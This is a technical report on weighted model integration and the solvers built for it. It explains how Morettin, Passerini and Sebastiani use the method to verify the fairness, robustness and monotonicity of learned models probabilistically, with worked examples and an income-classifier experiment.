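# Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani on verifying AI systems with weighted model integration

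## What is weighted model integration, and how is it computed?

Weighted model integration (WMI) is a method for computing probabilities when some variables are continuous, others are true-or-false, and logical rules connect them. In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024), Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani propose it as a general method for checking machine-learning systems. Their approach is to express the model, the property and the expected inputs in one formal language, then compute how likely the property is to hold. Researchers had already developed most of the techniques for probabilistic inference in general.

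Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Most such work on learned models is deterministic: the verifier either proves that no permitted input violates the property or returns a counterexample. This suits settings where an attacker searches for the worst case, but it suits others badly. For example, robustness requires that a small change to an input never changes a classifier's answer. Any classifier with more than one answer has a boundary between them, and a tiny change can flip the answer for inputs right beside it. As Morettin and colleagues point out, robustness over the whole input space is therefore unachievable if inputs near the boundary have any probability of occurring. A deterministic verifier reports a violation whether such inputs occur once in a billion cases or once in three.

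Probabilistic verification checks whether the postcondition holds with probability at least k, given that the precondition holds, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution (the prior). Setting k = 1 nearly recovers the deterministic requirement, but still allows violations that have probability zero under the prior. Some properties make no sense without a prior. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision, and those rates depend on who is in the population. Unlike in deterministic verification, one bad input is not enough to show that the requirement fails, so the verifier has to measure the combined probability of all bad inputs.

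### From satisfiability to integration

Weighted model integration starts from a yes-or-no problem, propositional satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet Morettin notes that solvers can handle instances with hundreds of thousands of variables. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends the question to formulas whose atoms, their smallest true-or-false parts, can also be statements in a mathematical theory. The theory here is linear real arithmetic (LRA), whose atoms are linear equalities and inequalities over real variables, such as x + y ≤ 1.

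The thesis illustrates this with the rule that a temperature sensor is faulty if it reads below −40 or above 200. The rule has three atoms, so there are eight ways to assign truth values. Five of them satisfy the rule as pure logic, but one of the five requires the temperature to be both below −40 and above 200, so an SMT solver rejects it and keeps the other four. Each of these four also defines a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, because it contains a conjunction of linear inequalities.

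Model counting finds how many assignments satisfy a formula, rather than just whether one exists. Weighted model counting (WMC) gives every literal (an atom or its negation) a non-negative weight. An assignment's weight is the product of its literals' weights, and the result is the sum of the weights of all satisfying assignments. In Morettin's weather example, rain requires clouds, and the sky cannot be both cloudy and bright, which leaves four possible states. If "rain" has weight 0.2, "cloudy" has weight 0.6 and every other literal has weight 1, the four states weigh 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.12, for a total of 2.72. The two cloudy states account for 0.72 of this, so the probability of cloud is 0.72/2.72, or about 0.26. The weights need not add up to one, because dividing by the total normalizes them.

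WMC is purely Boolean, however, and an income or a pixel intensity is not. In WMI each satisfying assignment stands for a region holding infinitely many points, so an integral takes the place of the single weight:

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ ∫ w(x) dx

Here Δ is an SMT formula. The sum has one term for every satisfying truth assignment that is arithmetically possible, and each integral runs over the region that its assignment describes, using the form that the weight function w takes there. Conditional probability is again a ratio:

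P(Γ | Δ) = WMI(Γ ∧ Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w)

Γ and Δ can be any formulas the language allows, however irregular the regions they define, which is the feature that matters for verification.

The weight function is a density that need not be normalised. It consists of functions that a computer can integrate over a polytope, combined through if-then-else conditions, sums and products. Polynomials are the usual choice because their sums, products and integrals over polytopes stay manageable, and because enough polynomial pieces can approximate any density. Four cubic pieces, for instance, give a recognisable bell curve.

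### The calculation in full

Morettin and colleagues give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two real variables, x and y, which lie between 0 and 1, and one Boolean variable, A. The formula's only other constraint is that x + y ≤ 1 if A is true. The weight function is a product of two factors. The first equals x where x + y ≤ 1 and 1 elsewhere, and the second equals 1 if A is true and y if A is false.

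The two atoms, A and x + y ≤ 1, have four possible combinations of truth values. The rule excludes the one where A is true and x + y > 1, which leaves three regions.

| Region | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| A true, x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| A false, x + y ≤ 1 | xy | 1/24 |
| A false, x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

In the top row, x runs from 0 to 1 − y. The inner integral of x is (1 − y)²/2, and integrating that over y from 0 to 1 gives 1/6. The integrand in the middle row has an extra factor of y, so the outer integral is of y(1 − y)²/2, which gives 1/24. In the bottom row, x runs from 1 − y to 1, an interval of length y, and integrating y · y gives 1/3.

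The total is 4/24 + 1/24 + 8/24 = 13/24. A is true only in the top row, so P(A) = (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13, or about 0.31. Other queries use the same numbers. For example, the probability that x + y ≤ 1 is (4/24 + 1/24)/(13/24) = 5/13. Each region has area 1/2, so under a constant weight P(A) would be exactly 1/3, slightly higher than with the weights used here.

The only difficulty is the number of regions. Each additional atom can double that number, and each region requires a separate integral. Most algorithms since 2015 are designed to integrate over fewer regions.

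### Enumerating everything, and then less

Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck introduced WMI and a first solver for it in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration* (2015). The solver searched exhaustively for satisfying assignments and computed an integral for each. They tried the solver on journey records for English motorways near Heathrow, computing the probability that a commuter covers three stretches in under 1,000 seconds. The probability was 0.449 on a morning when the first stretch takes more than 300 seconds. It fell to 0.063 on a Friday when that stretch takes more than 320 seconds, then rose to 0.227 with a report that traffic on the last stretch was averaging at least 95 km/h. Each query combines Boolean facts with inequalities over sums of variables, which many older methods for hybrid domains (those with both discrete and continuous variables)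 could not handle exactly.

In *Efficient Weighted Model Integration via SMT-Based Predicate Abstraction* (2017), Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani used a one-variable example to show that the 2015 definition can give equivalent formulas different integrals. The atoms x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 3 have weight 1, and x ≥ 1 has weight 1/2 whether it is true or false. The formula "0 ≤ x ≤ 3" then has integral 3. Rewriting it as "0 ≤ x < 1, or 1 ≤ x ≤ 3", which describes the same interval, adds the atom x ≥ 1, whose weight halves the integral to 3/2. A probability that depends on how the formula is written is no use for verification. The 2017 definition makes the weight a function of the variables' values instead of attaching weights to literals, so equivalent formulas always get the same integral.

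The revision also made possible a faster algorithm, WMI-PA. PA stands for predicate abstraction, a technique from software and hardware verification that finds which combinations of truth values a set of chosen conditions can take. WMI-PA first gives each condition inside the weight function a Boolean label. The SMT solver then lists the assignments to the Boolean atoms, including the labels, that at least one real point can satisfy. Each assignment determines which piece of the weight function applies. Substituting the assignment into the formula and simplifying removes many of the linear atoms. If only a conjunction of inequalities is left, one integral is enough. Otherwise, the solver enumerates partial assignments, which leave irrelevant atoms undecided. For example, given "x ≥ 0, and either x ≤ 2 or x ≤ 1", the solver can just set x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 2 to true. One integral from 0 to 2 then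 replaces separate integrals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

In the motorway tests, much of the work done by full enumeration is unnecessary. The distribution of travel time on each stretch depends on the quarter-hour in which the driver enters it. Once the entry times are fixed, the travel-time ranges for other quarter-hours are irrelevant, but full enumeration still decides, atom by atom, whether the travel time falls inside each of them. This splits a region into small pieces even though the same weight function applies to all of them. Morettin reports medians over ten random queries for each route length. On a four-step route, enumerating all total assignments required 15,105 integrals and 3,994 seconds, while WMI-PA required 2 integrals and 2 seconds. PRAiSE, a competing solver that eliminates variables symbolically, was much faster than plain enumeration but still took 6,722 seconds on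 six steps, compared with 86 for WMI-PA.

These are large gains, but in the same tables WMI-PA took 8,884 seconds on eight-step routes despite computing a median of only 6 integrals. By then the number of integrals was no longer what made the problem slow. Component caching, the standard way to speed up WMC, stores the answers to independent subproblems for reuse. It does not carry over easily to WMI because arithmetic constraints couple the variables too tightly, as Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani explain in the journal version of the work, *Advanced SMT techniques for weighted model integration* (2019).

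### Using the structure of the weight function

WMI-PA still computed more integrals than necessary, because its enumeration ignored how the weight function branches. Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2022), in *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness*, demonstrate this with two Boolean variables, A₁ and A₂, and a rectangle where x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 3. The weight function is a decision tree with six leaves, so six integrals should be enough, but WMI-PA computes 24 because it assigns a truth value to all five conditions in the tree. When A₁ is false, the weight depends only on A₂, and a single polynomial covers the whole rectangle for each value of A₂, yet WMI-PA splits the rectangle into six pieces. It also computes each integral twice when A₁ is true, once for each value of A₂, although A₂ doesn't affect the weight there.

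Another family of solvers, based on knowledge compilation, did exploit this structure. These solvers translate the whole problem into a diagram before computing anything, which works well when the diagram is compact, but often no compact diagram exists. For example, a product of N if-then-else terms becomes a diagram with 2ᴺ branches, while the encoding that WMI-PA uses grows only in proportion to N.

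The 2022 algorithm, SA-WMI-PA, keeps the SMT enumeration and adds the compilers' structure awareness. It steers the search with what Spallitta and colleagues call a conditional skeleton, a formula that is always true and so rules nothing out. To satisfy the skeleton, the solver must decide enough conditions to reach a leaf of the weight function, but it can leave the others undecided. An undecided Boolean variable means that two identical cases have merged, so the algorithm doubles the integral. An undecided inequality needs no correction, because the region of integration already includes both sides of it. In the example, this recovers the six integrals.

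They also ran the solvers on density estimation trees, which are decision trees whose leaves hold probability mass, learned from public datasets. Each query was a linear inequality over some share of the continuous variables. Knowledge compilation performed better when the inequality involved at most half of those variables, and SA-WMI-PA performed better when it involved more. A verification property that compares several quantities at once is closer to the harder case, where the inequality involves many variables.

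Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness*, replaced SA-WMI-PA with SAE4WMI, a simpler and faster algorithm that writes the skeleton out explicitly. It also fixes a problem with compound conditions such as "x₁ ≤ 2, or both x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 1". Solvers introduce auxiliary labels for these conditions, and the older algorithm had to assign truth values within a label's definition even on branches where the condition never came up. SAE4WMI activates each definition only on the branch that needs it. In one of the paper's examples, WMI-PA computes 20 integrals, SA-WMI-PA 11 and SAE4WMI 8, which is the minimum because the regions are not convex and have to be split. SAE4WMI also leaves more Boolean variables unassigned. The density estimation trees have many Boolean variables, so this let it match or beat knowledge compilation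 there, even on the queries with few continuous variables.

With so few integrals left, the time each one takes matters more. The enumeration does not depend on how the integrals are computed, so Spallitta and colleagues replaced the exact integrator with a Monte Carlo one, which estimates a polytope's volume and averages the weight over random points inside it. The integrals become approximate, but the logic is still handled exactly, so no sample can break a hard constraint. The change greatly reduced running times. Using 100,000 sample points per region instead of 100 made the error much smaller and added little time, because drawing points is fast compared with enumerating regions and estimating volumes. The Monte Carlo integrator also handled Gaussian densities directly, without approximating them with polynomials.

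They used that freedom for a first, small piece of verification. The example, taken from an earlier fairness verifier called FairSquare, is a hand-written program that decides whom to hire. The test is whether the hiring rate for a minority group is at least 0.9 times the rate for everyone else. FairSquare reports only whether a program passes, while SAE4WMI estimated the ratio itself. The original program failed, and a version that relied less on a feature linked to group membership passed with high probability. The estimates had no statistical guarantee on their relative error. Spallitta and colleagues described adding error diagnostics as a fundamental step towards using WMI in formal verification, and left it to future work.

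## How does a question about a learned model become a weighted model integral?

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (2023), Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani have the developer describe the system under verification, including any randomness in it, such as camera noise. The verifier, who might be a regulator, supplies the requirement: a precondition, a postcondition and a prior over the inputs the system will receive in use. A verifier who knows nothing about the environment can use a uniform prior.

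Because the system may be random, its general description is a distribution of outputs y given inputs x. A deterministic model y = f(x) is a special case. Multiplying this distribution by the prior gives a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, and the task is to check that

P(Post | Pre) ≥ k

for a chosen threshold k. The left-hand side is a conditional probability, so it is the usual ratio of two weighted model integrals:

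P(Post | Pre) = WMI(Pre ∧ Post, w) / WMI(Pre, w), where w = w_prior · w_system

The reduction works if linear formulas can express both conditions and the solver can integrate the weight function w. The product of two permitted weight functions is also permitted, and two formulas joined by "and" make another formula. A verifier can therefore write the prior and the property without knowing whether the developer will provide a neural network or a decision tree.

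The prior can also cover variables that are not inputs to the system. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant's gender. A fair hiring system should not use gender as an input, but checking the system for group fairness requires it.

Morettin and colleagues set three requirements for a general-purpose verifier. It should accept arbitrary distributions over continuous and discrete variables, including distributions learned from data. It should handle many kinds of model in a single language, and it should handle many kinds of property. Most existing tools give up some of this generality for speed. FairSquare, for instance, checks only group fairness, and users must build the population model from one-variable distributions.

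### Encoding priors and models

Density estimation trees (DETs), which Spallitta and colleagues used in their solver tests, can serve as learned priors. A DET divides the input space into boxes using conditions such as "hours per week ≤ 40", and each leaf spreads its share of the probability evenly over one box. The corresponding weight function is a nested if-then-else expression with a constant at each leaf.

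A sum-product network (SPN) builds a joint density from one-variable densities, without using conditions. It multiplies densities over different variables and takes weighted averages of densities over the same variables. Averaging several products lets it represent correlations, which a single product can't do because it makes the variables independent. WMI weight functions allow sums and products, so an SPN can also be written directly as a weight function.

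For a deterministic model, the system's weight is 1, and a formula allows only the pairs (x, y) in which y is the model's output for x. Since the inputs determine the outputs, the integral is in effect over the inputs alone. A decision tree becomes a set of nested if-then-else formulas whose leaves state the output, such as y = 1. The conditions can be any linear inequalities, so the splits don't have to be axis-aligned.

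A unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its formula is

(h = w·x + b) ∧ (y = ITE(h > 0; h; 0))

where ITE(c; a; b) means a if c holds and b if it doesn't, and w here stands for the unit's weights. Joining the formulas of all units with "and" gives the whole network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use an equivalent encoding for deterministic verification, and show by induction over the layers that it reproduces the network's output on every input. Convolutions and pooling have linear encodings too.

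To encode an ensemble, such as a random forest, one joins the formulas of its members and adds a formula for the average or majority vote. Whole systems can be encoded the same way. In an example from the 2023 paper, a security camera feeds two convolutional networks. One decides whether a person is authorised, the other estimates the person's distance from a gate, and a short rule unlocks the gate for an authorised person at most four metres away. The joint formula describes the gate's behaviour, so the verifier can check when the gate unlocks instead of testing each network in isolation. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists this kind of whole-system verification among the aims of Morettin's project.

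Linear arithmetic cannot encode curved functions exactly, so they have to be approximated. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function that squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, can be approximated as closely as desired by a chain of line segments. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses 35 segments to keep the error below 0.005. Many classifiers have a sigmoid only at the end, where the verifier can often leave it out. The sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when its input is positive, so checking the sign of that input gives the same decision. Sigmoids in the hidden layers are harder to avoid. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity in such networks is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, and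 gives this as the reason why existing monotonicity checkers handle only piecewise models.

To represent probability distributions, exact solvers need piecewise polynomials instead of Gaussian densities. The computation needed for exact integration grows only polynomially with the degree, so using a few high-degree pieces can be faster than using many low-degree ones.

### Properties of a single run

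For a protected group M, demographic parity depends on the ratio

parity ratio = P(accept | x ∈ M) / P(accept | x ∉ M)

Each of the two probabilities is a ratio of two integrals, so the calculation takes four integrals. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes 0.8 as a common lower limit for the ratio between the two probabilities. The February 2024 version of the WMI proposal also sets an upper limit, requiring this ratio to lie between 1 − δ and 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.2 the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.25, so a system that strongly favours the protected group also fails.

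Unlike demographic parity, equality of opportunity takes into account whether applicants are qualified, by adding qualification to both preconditions. Morettin and colleagues' example of qualification is a grade average above 3.5 or more than 20 years of experience, which is already a linear formula.

Treating group fairness as a volume predates the WMI proposal. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) combines a decision program with a program that generates a population, and computes the required probabilities as weighted volumes. FairSquare grew out of this approach, and its tests show how much the fairness result depends on the prior, which is the population model. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) examines decision trees that do not use a person's sex as an input. Every conclusive result was "fair" when the population model treated all features as independent, but several of the trees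 were unfair under models that captured correlations between features.

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input x₀. Writing c(x) for the classifier's decision, the two conditions are

Pre: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε  Post: c(x) = c(x₀)

The distance can be the largest difference in any one feature or the sum of the differences across features, because if-then-else terms can express absolute values and maxima. Euclidean distance involves squares, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. For a model that predicts a number, the postcondition instead limits how much the prediction may change.

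To test whether two predictors are equivalent, the verifier joins their formulas so that they share the same inputs:

Pre: true  Post: c₁(x) = c₂(x)

This is useful when a company replaces a large model with a compressed one. The two models can be different kinds, such as a neural network and a random forest.

### A worked example

The following example was invented for this report. Half of a population belongs to a protected group A, and everyone has a score x between 0 and 1. The joint weight is 1 − x for members and x for everyone else, so members tend to have lower scores. Each half has total weight 1/2, and the two weights add up to 1 at every score, so x is uniform over the whole population.

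A network with a single unit computes ReLU(2x − 1) and accepts anyone whose result exceeds 0.2. Its encoding is

(h = 2x − 1) ∧ (y = ITE(h > 0; h; 0)) ∧ (accept ↔ y > 0.2)

and the prior is ITE(A; 1 − x; x). The unit is off up to x = 0.5 and the result passes 0.2 at x = 0.6, so the network accepts scores above 0.6. For members, the integral of 1 − x from 0.6 to 1 is 0.08. For the others, the integral of x over the same range is 0.32.

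| Question | Pre and Post | Pre | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, if a member | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Accepted, if not a member | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Same decision as at 0.65, if x is within 0.1 of it | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Same decision as a tree that accepts above 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The parity ratio is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, far below 0.8, even though the network never reads A.

In the robustness example, scores within 0.1 of an applicant's 0.65 run from 0.55 to 0.75. The network rejects those up to 0.6, a quarter of the range, so the decision stays the same with probability 0.75. For an applicant at 0.69, the range is 0.59 to 0.79 and the network rejects only a twentieth of it, so the probability is 0.95. A deterministic verifier would return a counterexample for both applicants, but with a threshold of k = 0.9, the applicant at 0.69 passes and the one at 0.65 fails.

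### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern pairs of inputs. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of determinism, since showing that a program is not deterministic requires two runs with the same input and different outputs. Local robustness has only one variable input because x₀ is a constant, but in global robustness both inputs are variables, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

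Self-composition turns a question about two runs into a question about one larger system. It joins the formula to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name, and multiplies the weight function by a copy with the same renaming:

sc(χ) = χ ∧ χ′  sc(w) = w · w′

Here χ is the formula and the prime marks the renamed copy. Because the weights multiply, x and x′ are two independent draws from the same distribution. Morettin and colleagues illustrate this with a variable x between 0 and 1 that has weight x. The pair has weight x·x′ on the unit square, and a question such as "is x′ within ε of x?" becomes an integral over a diagonal band. For ε = 0.1 the probability is about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a uniform variable, because the draws are more likely to fall near 1.

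The copy needs its own inputs, hidden-unit values and outputs, since all of them can differ between the two runs. This doubles the number of variables. A model with d continuous inputs requires integrals in 2d dimensions, and its m ReLU units become 2m, each of which can be on or off. Both changes increase the amount of computation required.

**Individual fairness** requires similar people to receive the same decision:

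Pre: ‖x − x′‖ < ε  Post: c(x) = c(x′)

In the one-unit example with ε = 0.1, pairs of scores that differ by at most ε fill an area of 0.19 in the unit square. The network treats the two scores in such a pair differently only if they lie on opposite sides of 0.6, and those pairs fill an area of 0.01. Individual fairness therefore holds with probability 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95, although the same network has a parity ratio of 0.25. A good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on the other.

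A stricter version considers people who differ only in a protected attribute. Boetius and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy this trivially by withholding the attribute from the classifier. The one-unit network, for example, satisfies it because changing A never changes the network's decision. When the other features are continuous, the ratio also becomes 0/0, because two independent draws match exactly on a continuous feature with probability zero. The verifier has to allow a small tolerance or use one set of those features for both runs instead of a separate copy for each.

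Deterministic verifiers also use self-composition, and they must handle pairs of inputs on either side of a decision boundary. Athavale and colleagues require two similar inputs to receive the same class only if the network's confidence in one of them exceeds a threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adopts a similar definition and treats global robustness as global fairness with an empty set of sensitive attributes. Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons. For one trained on German credit data, they found robustness violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For another, trained on COMPAS data about reoffending, the verifier found pairs that differed in both ethnicity and prediction at a threshold of 0.99. It proved fairness at 0.999, after almost three hours. This approach needs no prior, which is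 an advantage when the population is unknown, but like other deterministic checks it does not account for how rare a violation is.

**Monotonicity** requires the output to rise with the input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that regulation imposes it in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The WMI version is

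Pre: x < x′  Post: f(x) < f(x′)

The strict inequality in the postcondition matters for ReLU networks, whose output is often constant over part of the input range. The one-unit network's output never decreases as the score rises, but it is 0 for every score up to 0.5. Two random scores are both in that range a quarter of the time, so the formula gives a probability of 0.75. Replacing < with ≤ raises the probability to 1. The regulatory rule corresponds to ≤, so a verifier who copies the published formula would be checking a stronger condition than the rule.

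**Robustness to noise** asks how often random error in the input leaves the decision the same:

Pre: x′ = x + n  Post: c(x) = c(x′)

Here n is the noise, which has its own distribution. Only the system needs a copy, because x′ is computed from x and n rather than drawn separately from the prior. This can save dimensions, because noise in one feature adds one variable to the integral, while copying the whole prior adds one for each input. If every score in the example gains an error spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the decision changes only for people whose error pushes their score past 0.6. This happens with probability 0.05, the average size of the error, so the decision stays the same with probability 0.95.

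### Neural networks as part of the property

All these properties refer directly to input features, which works for incomes and years of experience but not for photographs, because nobody can define "a stop sign is in view" in terms of pixels. Xie and colleagues proposed using a second network, trained to detect stop signs, as a predicate in the specification. The property becomes "if the detector outputs yes, the driving network outputs decelerate", and a solver can check it because both networks can be written as formulas. They suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such detectors as reference models.

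Their prototype is deterministic and works on very small images. For traffic signs at 16 × 16 pixels, it proved for each of ten classes that whenever the detector recognised the class, the main network did too. They suspect the low resolution made this possible. The prototype found counterexamples in all but one of the corresponding tests on handwritten digits, and that one ran out of time.

The probabilistic version would compute P(decelerate | stop sign detected) over a distribution of images. Morettin and colleagues have described it but not built it. It would need a prior over images, which no one could write by hand, so they assume the verifier supplies a validated learned model such as an SPN. For the security gate, they suggest a predicate that detects whether anyone is in the frame, and a check on the statement "if the gate unlocks, someone is there". Their version computes the probability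 of the whole implication, which is true whenever the gate stays locked. If the gate unlocks in 1% of frames and nobody is there in half of those, the implication holds with probability 0.995, but the probability that someone is there, given that the gate unlocks, is only 0.5.

The larger difficulty is that the detector can make mistakes. If it misses a real stop sign, that image fails the precondition and drops out of both integrals, so the result is no lower even if the car drives past the sign. Morettin and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the predicate is already certified. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to make it less likely that both miss the same signs.

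## What did the income-classifier test show, and what does such a probability guarantee?

Morettin and colleagues tried the reduction on a small classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year. They took the idea from Adult, a public income dataset common in fairness research, but generated their own data so they could include or leave out a wage penalty for women.

Their generator gives each person a gender, weekly hours averaging about 35 and work experience averaging about 20 years. The hourly wage is (500 × years of experience + 30,000)/1,920, times a random factor close to 1. Annual income is 48 × weekly hours × hourly wage, so someone with average hours and experience earns $35,000, exactly the threshold. The biased version lowers women's wages and raises men's by the same proportion, which the published table misprints as "01", probably meaning 0.1. At 10%,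 the average woman would earn $31,500 and the average man $38,500.

For each version, they used 10,000 instances to learn the prior and another 10,000 to train the classifier. The prior was a density estimation tree that included gender. The classifier, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 8 units, received only hours, experience and wage. Its accuracy reached 0.9 in both versions after about 300 passes through the data. Throughout training, an exact solver computed demographic parity, monotonicity in each feature, and robustness to people exaggerating their experience. The exaggeration ranged from 0 to 15 years and averaged 5, with small amounts the most likely.

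In the biased version, the parity ratio fell sharply as accuracy rose. Gender was not an input to the network, but the wage carried information about it. The same network was monotonic in every feature and fairly robust to exaggeration. The unbiased network was just as accurate but less robust, and it violated monotonicity in one feature about 20% of the time. Checking only accuracy would have missed the problems in both networks, and a developer who looked only at monotonicity would have preferred the discriminatory one.

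The feature at fault is the hourly wage in the paper's text but hours per week in the figure caption. Morettin and colleagues' February 2024 version has the same conflict, and its caption also places the exception in the biased case. The data generator supports the text. Without the wage penalty, experience almost determines the wage, so a network can predict income from experience and hours without using the wage. Such a network would behave erratically as the wage changes and would be sensitive to exaggerated experience, which matches the results. Morettin and colleagues also suspect that the network did not use the wage. With the penalty, experience is a poorer substitute for the wage because the wage also depends on gender. No other feature can substitute for weekly hours, with or without the penalty.

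Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani argue that because their probabilities are exact, repeating the training would show only how stable the training is. That is true of the probabilities for each network, but one pair of networks isn't enough to tell whether a wage penalty tends to produce more monotonic networks. That would take many training runs.

### What the 20% measures

The 20% is a share of pairs. The solver compares two people who differ in one feature and checks whether the higher value gets the higher output. Morettin and colleagues interpret the 20% as a share of the input space, which can be very different. Suppose an output climbs steadily over the first half of a feature's range, drops almost vertically back to its starting value, and makes the same climb again. The output falls over almost none of the range, yet a quarter of all pairs are in the wrong order.

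For this property they replaced the learned prior with a uniform one, reasoning that monotonicity should hold for any population. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often real applicants would be affected. Wage and experience rise together in the data, but a uniform prior gives unusual combinations, such as a novice on a top wage or a veteran on a low one, as much weight as common ones. The training data contained few such people.

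The monotonicity test for experience has a different problem. In the generator, experience affects income only through the wage, so once hours and wage are fixed, a perfect predictor would ignore experience. That predictor would score zero, because the test requires a strictly higher output for more experience. The networks' high scores for experience therefore show that they learned a correlation rather than the rule.

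### The verdict depends on the population

The earlier verifier FairSquare (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) addresses only the fairness part of this test. It fills the region of interest with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute. Boxes inside the region give a lower bound on its probability, and boxes outside it give an upper bound. The tool adds boxes until the bounds on the fairness ratio fall on one side of the threshold. As Morettin and colleagues say, computing parity, monotonicity and noise robustness with one solver was new.

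The simple hiring program in the FairSquare paper shows how much the result depends on the prior. It hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the population model, experience averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 5. College rank averages 25 with a standard deviation of 10, and minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower. The program then hires about 19% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants. A repaired version counts each year of experience five times, which raises the rates to 87% and 82%. The table gives the ratio of the two rates for this population and for two others, with the gap in college rank removed or doubled. The threshold for the ratio is 0.9.

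| Gap in college rank | Original program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 places | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 10 places | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The original program passes when there is no gap, and even the repaired program fails when the gap is ten places. Each verdict is correct for its own population.

Whoever chooses the prior can therefore determine the result. For instance, any program that does not read the protected attribute passes automatically under a prior that treats all features as independent. The tests in *Quantifying Program Bias* suggest that checking a program against several plausible populations is a partial remedy. One decision tree failed under both of the priors that captured correlations. After the researchers changed it to overturn 15% of its low-salary decisions for women, it passed under both, but its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

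A verifier that estimates probabilities from random samples has some chance of returning the wrong verdict. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents such a verifier, describes FairSquare's guarantee as stronger in theory because FairSquare never answers incorrectly. Exact weighted model integration has the same advantage, but both guarantees apply only to the encoded model and the assumed prior, not to the real world.

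The prior assumed in the income test was crude. Morettin and colleagues required between 1,000 and 2,000 instances per leaf, so 10,000 instances allow at most ten leaves. The density within each leaf is uniform, so the wage does not rise with experience there. The parity ratio is exact for a population made of at most ten such uniform blocks, but only approximate for the population the generator produces, even though the researchers knew that population's formula.

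Small errors in the prior matter most when the reported failure rate is low. If the prior can be wrong by one percentage point about the probability of an event, a reported failure rate of 0.1% could mean a true rate of 1.1%. The error is larger for small groups, because a group's acceptance rate is calculated by dividing by the group's probability. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the same one-point error can move its acceptance rate by 20 points.

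### Who supplies the prior and the model

In their 2023 workshop paper, Morettin and colleagues explicitly assume that the property contains no errors and that the prior describes the environment accurately. They have the verifier supply the prior and the developer only model the system, so the developer cannot pick a favourable population.

In the camera and gate example, the developer has to model the camera's sensor noise. The February 2024 version treats this noise as approximately Gaussian and independent for each pixel, and deliberately overestimates it. Given a validated distribution of scenes from the verifier, the solver can compute how often the gate's decision on a noisy image matches its decision on the clean one.

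Both parties can still make mistakes in their part of the work. Independent pixel noise doesn't describe rain on the lens or low sun, which change many pixels at once. Overestimating the noise usually makes the result more cautious, but not always, because a larger disturbance can move the input past a narrow region of wrong answers where a smaller one would put it. A regulator would also have to confirm that the formula matches the system the developer installs. Morettin and colleagues leave open how to validate a distribution of camera scenes.

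This division of labour is more practical for data about people. *Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, perhaps built from census data, and that organisations would have to measure their programs against the current version. It also points out that FairSquare's boxes can serve as a certificate, because an outside party can confirm that the boxes lie in the right regions and recompute their probabilities without trusting the tool. A public population model would still miss some differences, because a particular bank's applicants are not a random sample of the country.

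### Random noise and deliberate attack

The exaggeration test in the income experiment assumes that people inflate their experience by an amount unrelated to whether doing so helps them. Real applicants have the most reason to exaggerate when they are just below the cut-off. If they know roughly where the cut-off is, decisions will change more often than the computed probability implies.

An attacker is the extreme case, because the calculation averages over a distribution of changes and an attacker chooses the change. In the earlier one-unit example, the decision on the applicant at 0.69 stayed the same under random changes of up to 0.1 with probability 0.95. Someone who wants this applicant rejected can lower the score by 0.09, to the cut-off, and will succeed every time. An attacker who can keep trying may also find a rare failure by guessing at random. A failure with probability one in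 a million will turn up at least once in a million independent attempts with probability 0.63.

Morettin and colleagues accept this limit and offer the probabilistic check for random noise "rather than a rational attacker". Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise treats worst-case robustness as a security concern, and considers the proportion of failures more useful for reliability in benign settings, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough.

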